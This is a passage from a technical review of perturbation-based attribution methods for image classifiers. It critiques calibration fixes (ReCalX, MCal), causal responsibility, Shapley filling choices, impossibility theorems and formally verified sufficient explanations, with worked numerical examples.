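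Qiu and colleagues applied the weights to RISE, occlusion and LIME, and report improvements in automatic tests and in a user study. However, the estimate is flawed because h measures how closely an image resembles one of the known classes. An untouched photograph of empty snow is normal but may resemble none of them. If an investigator removes a bear from a photograph and fills the hole flawlessly, h can still fall because the bear is gone. The method would then treat lost evidence as abnormality, although it is supposed to separate the two.

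Simple subtraction would make this worse for occlusion. Suppose covering a region leaves the class score unchanged at 0.9, and s is 0.5. Subtracting the weighted score of 0.45 from the original 0.9 gives the region an importance of 0.45, even though the classifier did not use it.

### ReCalX: correcting confidence at each level of masking

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, treat the problem as one of confidence. A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Many classifiers become badly calibrated when parts of the input are missing.

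To show why this matters, Decker and colleagues measured how useful a set of regions S is for predicting the true class. The loss for one image is −ln(probability of the true class). The *predictive power* of S is the average loss with everything masked, minus the average loss with only S visible. They prove that

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The *baseline bias* is the divergence between the true class frequencies and the classifier's output for a fully masked image. The *information* is how much the output with S visible reduces uncertainty about the true class. The *calibration error* is the average divergence between the true class frequencies, given that output, and the output's probabilities.

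The proof is short for a plain filling. With S visible, the average loss equals the initial uncertainty about the class, minus the information, plus the calibration error. With everything masked, all images look the same, so they provide no information and the loss is the initial uncertainty plus the baseline bias. The difference between the two losses gives the formula. With blur, fully masked images still differ, so the formula needs further terms.

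Suppose there are two equally common classes. For a blank image, the classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.8, which makes the baseline bias 0.223. With S visible, it picks the right class 80% of the time, but always with a probability of 0.99. The information is 0.193 and the calibration error is 0.429, so the predictive power is

0.223 + 0.193 − 0.429 = −0.013

A region that lets the classifier answer correctly 80% of the time appears slightly worse than useless, because the classifier is far too confident when it is wrong.

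The remedy, ReCalX, divides all logits by a number T, the *temperature*, before turning them into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k/T) / the sum over all classes of exp(z_j/T)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together without changing which is highest. In the example, T = 3.3 lowers 0.99 to 0.80 and removes the calibration error for S.

Ordinary *temperature scaling* finds one value of T on intact images. ReCalX finds a separate value for each level of masking:

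1. Divide the masking levels into ten ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100% of the input.
2. Take 200 images with known labels and make ten masked copies of each in every range.
3. For each range, find the T that gives the lowest average loss on its 2,000 copies.
4. When making a map, use the T that matches the share of the image under the mask.

Decker and colleagues tested the result on at least 5,000 other images. The table shows the highest calibration error at any masking level for ImageNet classifiers when the masked areas are filled with zeros. SigLIP is a model that matches images with written labels.

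| Network | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Using a single temperature made the vision transformer's calibration worse, because a correction for whole images doesn't suit images with holes. The calibration error of most of the networks grew as more of the image was removed, but ResNet50 was least reliable when only a little was missing.

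### Do better probabilities make better maps?

The reductions in the table are largely expected, since ReCalX adjusts T to minimise a loss that includes the calibration error. It is harder to show that the maps improved. Decker and colleagues report that tiny changes to the input altered the maps less after the correction. The average change fell from 1.50 to 1.16 for LIME on the vision transformer, and from 1.43 to 1.36 for KernelSHAP on ResNet50.

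They also ranked the columns in tabular datasets, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the network. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three columns raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. The columns ReCalX ranked highest therefore held more information about the label, though, as with ROAR, this doesn't show that the original network relied on them.

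*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) compared the maps with areas that people consider important. For Shapley values, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 on DenseNet and from 0.126 to 0.172 on the vision transformer. The share of positive importance inside the box around the object rose only slightly on DenseNet, from 0.362 to 0.382. These tests give higher scores to maps that highlight the object, whether or not the classifier uses it.

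ReCalX can also assign importance to regions the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier ignores the right half of a photograph, so its two logits differ by 4 with or without that half. If ReCalX uses a temperature of 1 for the intact image and 2 for half-masked images, masking the right half lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.98 to 0.88. Occlusion then gives the ignored half an importance of 0.10, which comes entirely from the change in temperature. Comparing only images with equal amounts of masking would avoid this.

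A more fundamental problem is that ReCalX may hide what an investigator wants to discover. It uses true labels to decide how confident the classifier should have been, so if a classifier is wrongly certain about a few scattered pixels, ReCalX reduces that certainty. It preserves the order of the classes for each image, but most attribution maps measure the size of the score.

### A bound that rules nothing out

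Decker and colleagues also state a theorem about individual maps. Let φ be the map for an image with d regions, and φ* the map that a perfectly calibrated version of the classifier would give. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

average over the regions of (φ − φ*)² ≤ 2 × (highest calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ))

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is √(8 × 3.00) = 4.9. A Shapley value computed from probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so two such values differ by at most 2, and the left side cannot exceed 4. The inequality therefore holds for any two maps, even if one is correct and the other is random.

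For ResNet50, better calibration with ReCalX lowers the right side of the theorem's inequality from 5.7 to 4.9, which is still above 4. The second term drops below 4 only at confidence levels below about 86%, and even at 50% it is 2.4. This term doesn't depend on the image, the number of regions or the quality of the classifier. As printed in both papers, the theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for an individual map, and the support for ReCalX comes from the decomposition and the experiments.

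### Correcting the classes as well

Temperature can't stop a network from seeing crossword puzzles. If ResNet-50 gives "crossword puzzle" a probability of 0.9 for a masked flatworm, ReCalX may lower that to 0.3, but "crossword puzzle" still comes first. Sridhar and colleagues therefore developed MCal, which can change the order of the classes. It takes the list of logits z and computes

corrected logits = Wz + b

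where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, one per class. If a masked scan has logits of 2 for "healthy" and 1 for "tumor", adding a constant of 1.5 to "tumor" reverses the decision.

The program fits W and b on pairs of masked and original images, so that the corrected output for the masked image predicts the classifier's answer for the original as well as possible. This needs no true labels and does not change the network's weights. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level of masking, as in ReCalX.

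They measured missingness bias by how much the frequencies of the predicted classes shift when parts of the input are missing. If a classifier predicts "tumor" and "healthy" equally often on whole scans but 20% and 80% of the time on masked ones, the divergence is 0.19. They tested MCal on medical images, questions and tables, using a vision transformer, the language model Llama 3.1 and XGBoost. It often reduced the shift more than retraining or built-in support for missing parts did. Simple replacements gave inconsistent results. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP also produced better rankings with MCal, judged by whether the highest-ranked parts preserved the original confidence.

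The comparison favors MCal. At the best value of b, the average corrected probabilities on the training examples equal the class frequencies for the original images, which is close to what the measure rewards. Temperature scaling can't improve the measure because it never changes the predicted class. The class frequencies can also match when individual answers are wrong. If as many answers change from "tumor" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumor", the shift is zero.

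MCal has 20 adjustable numbers with four classes but 1,001,000 with ImageNet's 1,000, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that with so many it may fit its training examples too closely. It also needs the logits, which companies that offer access to a model over the internet may not provide. The map describes the corrected classifier. The correction is a smaller change than retraining, but an investigator who wants to know why the original network gave its answer still has to show that the correction didn't alter the reason.

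Some drift towards "healthy" is also correct when patches are removed from a brain scan. Sridhar and colleagues removed up to 15 of every 16 patches, which must often have removed the tumour. "Healthy" then correctly describes what remains of the image, but the measure still counts the change as bias. The drift persisted when they spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be, so lost evidence is probably not the whole explanation. A cleaner test would use scans in which doctors had outlined the tumour, and mask only the tissue outside it.

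## Formal accounts of causal reliance and their limits

Even with a perfectly neutral filling, an unchanged decision could mean either that the classifier did not use the covered region or that the rest of the input was enough to produce the same decision. Formal definitions of causation can distinguish these two cases.

### Causes and responsibility

The simplest test for a cause, which goes back to David Hume, is whether the effect would have occurred without it. The test fails whenever something else would have produced the same effect. In the OR version of the two-region example, removing either the bear or the snow alone leaves the decision unchanged, so by this test neither is a cause. In 2005, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of *actual cause* that allows other things to be changed before Hume's test is applied.

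Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) simplified the definition for pictures in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*. A region R is a cause of the decision if there is a set W of other regions such that

- covering any or all of W leaves the decision unchanged, and
- covering W and R together changes it.

The *responsibility* of R, a measure Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004, is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of regions in the smallest such W. If covering R alone changes the decision, k is 0 and the responsibility is 1. If no such W exists, R is not a cause and its responsibility is 0.

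In the OR version, covering the bear overturns the decision only if the snow is already covered, so k is 1 and the bear has a responsibility of 1/2, as does the snow. In the AND version, covering either region alone overturns the decision, so each has a responsibility of 1. A region the classifier ignores has a responsibility of 0. Responsibility therefore distinguishes all three cases, unlike occlusion and Shapley values.

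A region's responsibility doesn't show whether that region alone is sufficient for the decision. Suppose a classifier needs any two of three regions. Covering one region changes nothing, but covering a second overturns the decision, so each region has a responsibility of 1/2. Each would have the same responsibility if there were only two regions and either was enough alone. Responsibility also ignores any change in the score that leaves the same class on top.

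### Searching for responsible regions

Computing responsibility exactly would mean covering every combination of pixels. Chockler and colleagues' program, CET, approximates it:

1. Divide the image at random into four parts.
2. Cover the parts in all 15 possible combinations and calculate the responsibility of each part.
3. Divide every part with a responsibility above zero into four smaller parts and repeat. Stop when the parts are narrower or shorter than a tenth of the image, or when all four have the same responsibility.
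4. Do this for 50 random divisions and average the results to rank the pixels.
5. Restore pixels to a blank image in order of rank until the original class returns.

The search assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible parts. Chockler and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail in theory but say they never saw it fail in practice.

Step 3 has a problem with redundant evidence. If the snow is visible while the program subdivides the bear, covering parts of the bear can't change the decision, so all the smaller parts get zero. The snow would have to stay covered during the subdivision, but the published pseudocode doesn't include this. The final set of pixels is sufficient for the decision with the chosen background colour, but it may include unnecessary pixels because step 5 never removes any.

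CET is mainly meant to explain how classifiers label photographs in which something partly hides the object, so that the evidence lies in separate pieces. Chockler and colleagues added obstructions to ImageNet photographs and checked whether the explanations included any obstructed pixels. More than 60% of CET's explanations included none, which they report as almost 20% better than RISE, the next best method.

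This is a fairer test than comparing a map with the outline of the object, because an obstruction added afterwards is unlikely to be real evidence for the class. But CET's explanations were also the smallest, and a small region is less likely to touch the obstruction by chance. Size can't fully account for the results, since an older program, DeepCover, produced smaller regions than RISE that overlapped the obstructions more.

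CET did not have this lead on unobstructed photographs. In a collection of images with a red panda at a known position in each, it located the panda in 72.3% of cases, compared with 76.7% for DeepCover, 70.7% for extremal perturbations and 55.8% for RISE.

In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) turn the idea of a smallest sufficient set into a score for attribution maps. They restore pixels in the order given by a map and record the share of pixels needed to roughly recover the original output. They argue that this matches the causal definition better than deletion and insertion curves do. Like insertion, the score doesn't detect a missing region in the OR version.

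### Two ways to fill in a copied feature

Chockler and colleagues treat the regions of an image as independent of one another. An investigator can set any pixel to any value, but in real photographs the content of one region is strongly correlated with that of neighboring regions. Researchers disagree about whether the content used to fill a masked region should preserve these correlations.

*Conditional* filling draws the missing value from values that occur with the rest of the input, while *independent* filling draws it from its overall distribution, regardless of the rest of the input. Janzing and colleagues calculated the effect of each on their function, which returns x₁ and ignores its copy, x₂. The table shows the results for the input (1, 1), where the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5. The losses from removing one input follow from the same averages.

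| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed, conditional filling | 0 | 0 |
| Loss when removed, independent filling | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional filling | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value, independent filling | 0.5 | 0 |

With conditional filling, removing x₁ causes no loss because its value can be inferred from x₂. The function appears to use neither input when judged by the losses, and both equally when judged by the Shapley values. With independent filling, x₁ is credited with the whole difference between the output and the average output.

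Under conditional filling, x₂ gets a Shapley value of 0.25 even though it has no effect on the function, because learning x₂ changes the average output. Janzing and colleagues explain that the guarantee of a zero value for features without an effect applies to the averages used in the calculation, not to the function itself.

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent filling on the grounds that setting an input by hand breaks its connection with the other inputs but leaves the connections among those others intact, so the others should keep their usual joint distribution. Lundberg and Lee defined their Shapley values with conditional filling and used independent filling as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the later attempts to improve it a mistake.

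Besides its agreement with the rules of probability, defenders of conditional filling have two main arguments, one of which is that independent filling creates off-distribution inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) accepts this but points out that conditional filling has the drawback of requiring a model of how the features are related.

The other argument concerns *indirect influence*. Suppose a lender's program receives each applicant's race but never uses it, relying instead on postcode, which is closely related to race. Independent filling gives race zero importance, while conditional filling gives it nonzero importance, which could alert an auditor to discrimination. Some researchers consider this an advantage, while others find it paradoxical to assign importance to an input that the program ignores.

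*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which sets features by hand, as Janzing and colleagues do, but also counts effects that travel through other features. This requires knowing which features cause which. Counting these effects would make little difference for photographs, because the bear and the light cause all the pixels, and setting one pixel by hand has no effect on the rest.

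The two fillings therefore measure different things, and they give the same result only when the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every paper name the version it uses. The independent version is the right one for causal reliance. The difference matters in practice once the copy and the original no longer appear together, as happened when someone removed the copyright tag from a picture of a horse.

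### What the impossibility theorem covers

Choosing how to fill in removed features doesn't guarantee that readers can learn what they want to know from the resulting map. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024). They consider a reader who wants to know what happens when one feature changes slightly from its present value, for example whether a slightly higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. The reader sees only the attribution and has to choose between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls".

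The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs. It is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

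A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a pixel, now 0.5, and the reference is black, or 0. By completeness, the attribution must equal f(0.5) − f(0). If three models all output 0.8 at a brightness of 0.5 and 0.3 at 0, the attribution is 0.5 for each. But near a brightness of 0.5, the first model's output could rise with brightness, the second's could fall and the third's could stay level. A reader who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model produced it. Conversely, two models that behave identically near 0.5 get different attributions if their outputs for black differ.

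Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions to extend this to many features:

- The reference inputs include values outside the small range that the reader is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question within that range with simple behaviour, made of straight pieces, outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

"No better than random guessing" here refers to the sum of two success rates, that of a reader's rule when the output rises and that of the same rule when it falls. The sum is 100% for any rule that ignores the model. For example, a coin toss gives 50% and 50%, and always answering "rises" gives 100% and 0%. The theorem shows that no rule based on the attribution alone can achieve a higher sum when each rate is taken from the model on which it is lowest.

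The result therefore concerns the worst case, and a particular network might be easier to interpret. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and measured how well attributions predicted the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Derivatives, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

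The image results are weak evidence about occlusion maps, because each test changed a single pixel slightly. The theorem doesn't apply to occlusion, RISE or optimised masks, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that nobody has established mathematically when such methods are reliable. The theorem also concerns small changes, whereas covering a region is a large one. In the one-pixel example, the attribution of 0.5 is exactly the loss from painting the pixel black.

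### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose to define the question first and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, for instance, one can try n random values of the feature within a range of width δ. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and that any dependence worth finding changes it by at least ε somewhere in the range. The change then can't be confined to a very narrow interval, and the chance of detecting it is

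1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of revealing the dependence, and five runs together have a 92% chance. A feature with no effect never causes a false alarm.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same sizes of change, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. This is a worst-case figure, and a real network's dependence will often be detectable in far fewer runs. Testing only whether painting over the watermark changes the decision takes one run for each combination of photograph and filling.

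*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes a different claim, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are closely correlated. "Complete" has another meaning here, roughly that the ranking orders every pair of features. The proof requires only that equally good models can rely on different features. Suppose one trained network uses x₁ and another uses its near-copy x₂. A faithful ranking has to put x₁ higher for the first network and x₂ higher for the second, so it isn't stable. If the ranking stays the same, it is wrong about at least one network unless it leaves the two features unordered, which makes it incomplete.

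This matters for learning which features are important for a task in general, but it does not prevent a method from explaining a single trained network, because that network's map need not match another's.

### Proving that a region is sufficient

Sampling can miss a rare exception, but *formal verification* proves that a network's decision is the same for every input in a given range. Applied to explanations, it gives a much stricter notion of sufficiency than searches that test each subset with only one filling of the remaining pixels. A set of pixels S is *provably sufficient* if the decision can't change while S stays fixed and the other pixels each vary by up to ε, in any combination.

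Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. A network receives the inputs 0, 1 and 1, and scores 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. To test whether the last two inputs are sufficient for this decision, the verifier keeps them at 1 and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1. One unit computes 2 × first + 2 × second + third, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network gives scores between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Class 2 therefore scores higher whatever value the first input takes in that range, so the last two inputs are sufficient.

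Provable sufficiency rules out cases like the ladybug photograph, where the classifier's decision changed to eft when a few pixels were restored. The proof allows each pixel its original value, so restoring more of the photograph can't change the decision. This also makes possible a simple search that starts with every pixel fixed, releases them one by one, and fixes a pixel again if the verifier finds that the decision could change.

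Like Carter and colleagues' subsets, the result is only *subset-minimal*, meaning that removing any pixel would make it insufficient, but a smaller sufficient set may exist. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes finding the smallest one as Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general networks, roughly because one has to search through the subsets and, for each subset, through all possible fillings. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) also distinguishes subset-minimal sets from smallest ones, but for simpler networks that process each feature separately and add the results.

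Even a single check is NP-complete, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A 28 × 28 image needs 784 checks. Bassan and colleagues shorten these checks by merging units that behave alike and tracking the resulting error. Any set sufficient for the smaller network is then provably sufficient for the original. If a proof fails because the error is too large, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again.

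| Average over 100 images | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the original network (seconds) | 208 | 1,838 | 23,504 |
| Time with merged units (seconds) | 122 | 1,181 | 10,235 |
| Sufficient input subsets that pass the check | 22% | 0% | 6% |

The last row covers subsets found by Carter and colleagues' 2018 method. Few of them pass, but the method tests sufficiency with only one filling and does not guarantee it for others. The failures show that small, carefully chosen changes to the remaining pixels can change the decision.

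The verified version also has a weakness when ε is small, because the "removed" part of the photograph is only slightly altered. With an ε of 0.1, a snow pixel with a brightness of 0.9 stays between 0.8 and 1, so the snow still looks like snow. If no such change alters the network's classification, the empty set is provably sufficient in both the OR and AND versions. If small changes easily alter the classification, the set has to include many pixels just to block adversarial changes. A provably sufficient set with a small ε therefore shows where the network is vulnerable more than where it finds its evidence. Letting the other pixels take any value would avoid this problem but make the proofs harder.

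The other obstacle is the size of the network and the input. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that fully minimal explanations are hard to compute for networks with more than tens of non-linear units or for inputs with many features. On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time while checking a pixel. The usual procedure then keeps that pixel in the explanation, so the explanation can end up covering much of the image.

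De Palma and colleagues instead sort the pixels into three groups: those for which the verifier proves that the decision is safe, those for which it finds a change that overturns the decision, and those for which it finds neither in time. This weaker kind of explanation worked for a handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 non-linear units. Only a small part of the image had known counterexamples, and those pixels suggested how one digit could turn into another.

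The network came from research on training networks that are easy to verify, so ordinary networks may be harder to verify. They are also much larger. The first layer of VGG-16 alone has 3.2 million non-linear units, because it applies 64 filters at each of 224 × 224 positions.

### A region is not a property

A proof about a set of pixels doesn't establish which of their features the classifier uses. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, the class probability fell most when the grey square covered a wheel. The square removed the round outline, the spoke pattern and the tyre's dark colour together, so the occlusion map can't show which of these the network used.

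The two-region example also applies to properties. Let A be the wheel's round outline and B its dark colour. Covering the wheel removes both, and the score drops by 0.8 whether the classifier needs both properties or only one. The wheel's responsibility is 1 in either case.

Separating the properties requires changing one while keeping the others. Swapping the colour channels of whole photographs did this for colour, and showed that VGG16 depended on colour far more for school buses than for minivans. Shape and texture are harder to separate. Cutting the wheel into small squares and shuffling them would break the outline and preserve the colours, but it would also add edges that no wheel has. A fall in the score could then come from those edges, as it can from the edges of a grey patch.

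*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) moves formal explanations from pixels to concepts. The definition of a cause extends easily to concepts, because W and R can be sets of properties as well as regions. In practice, removing a concept such as "round" from a photograph without changing anything else is difficult, and for many properties it is impossible.
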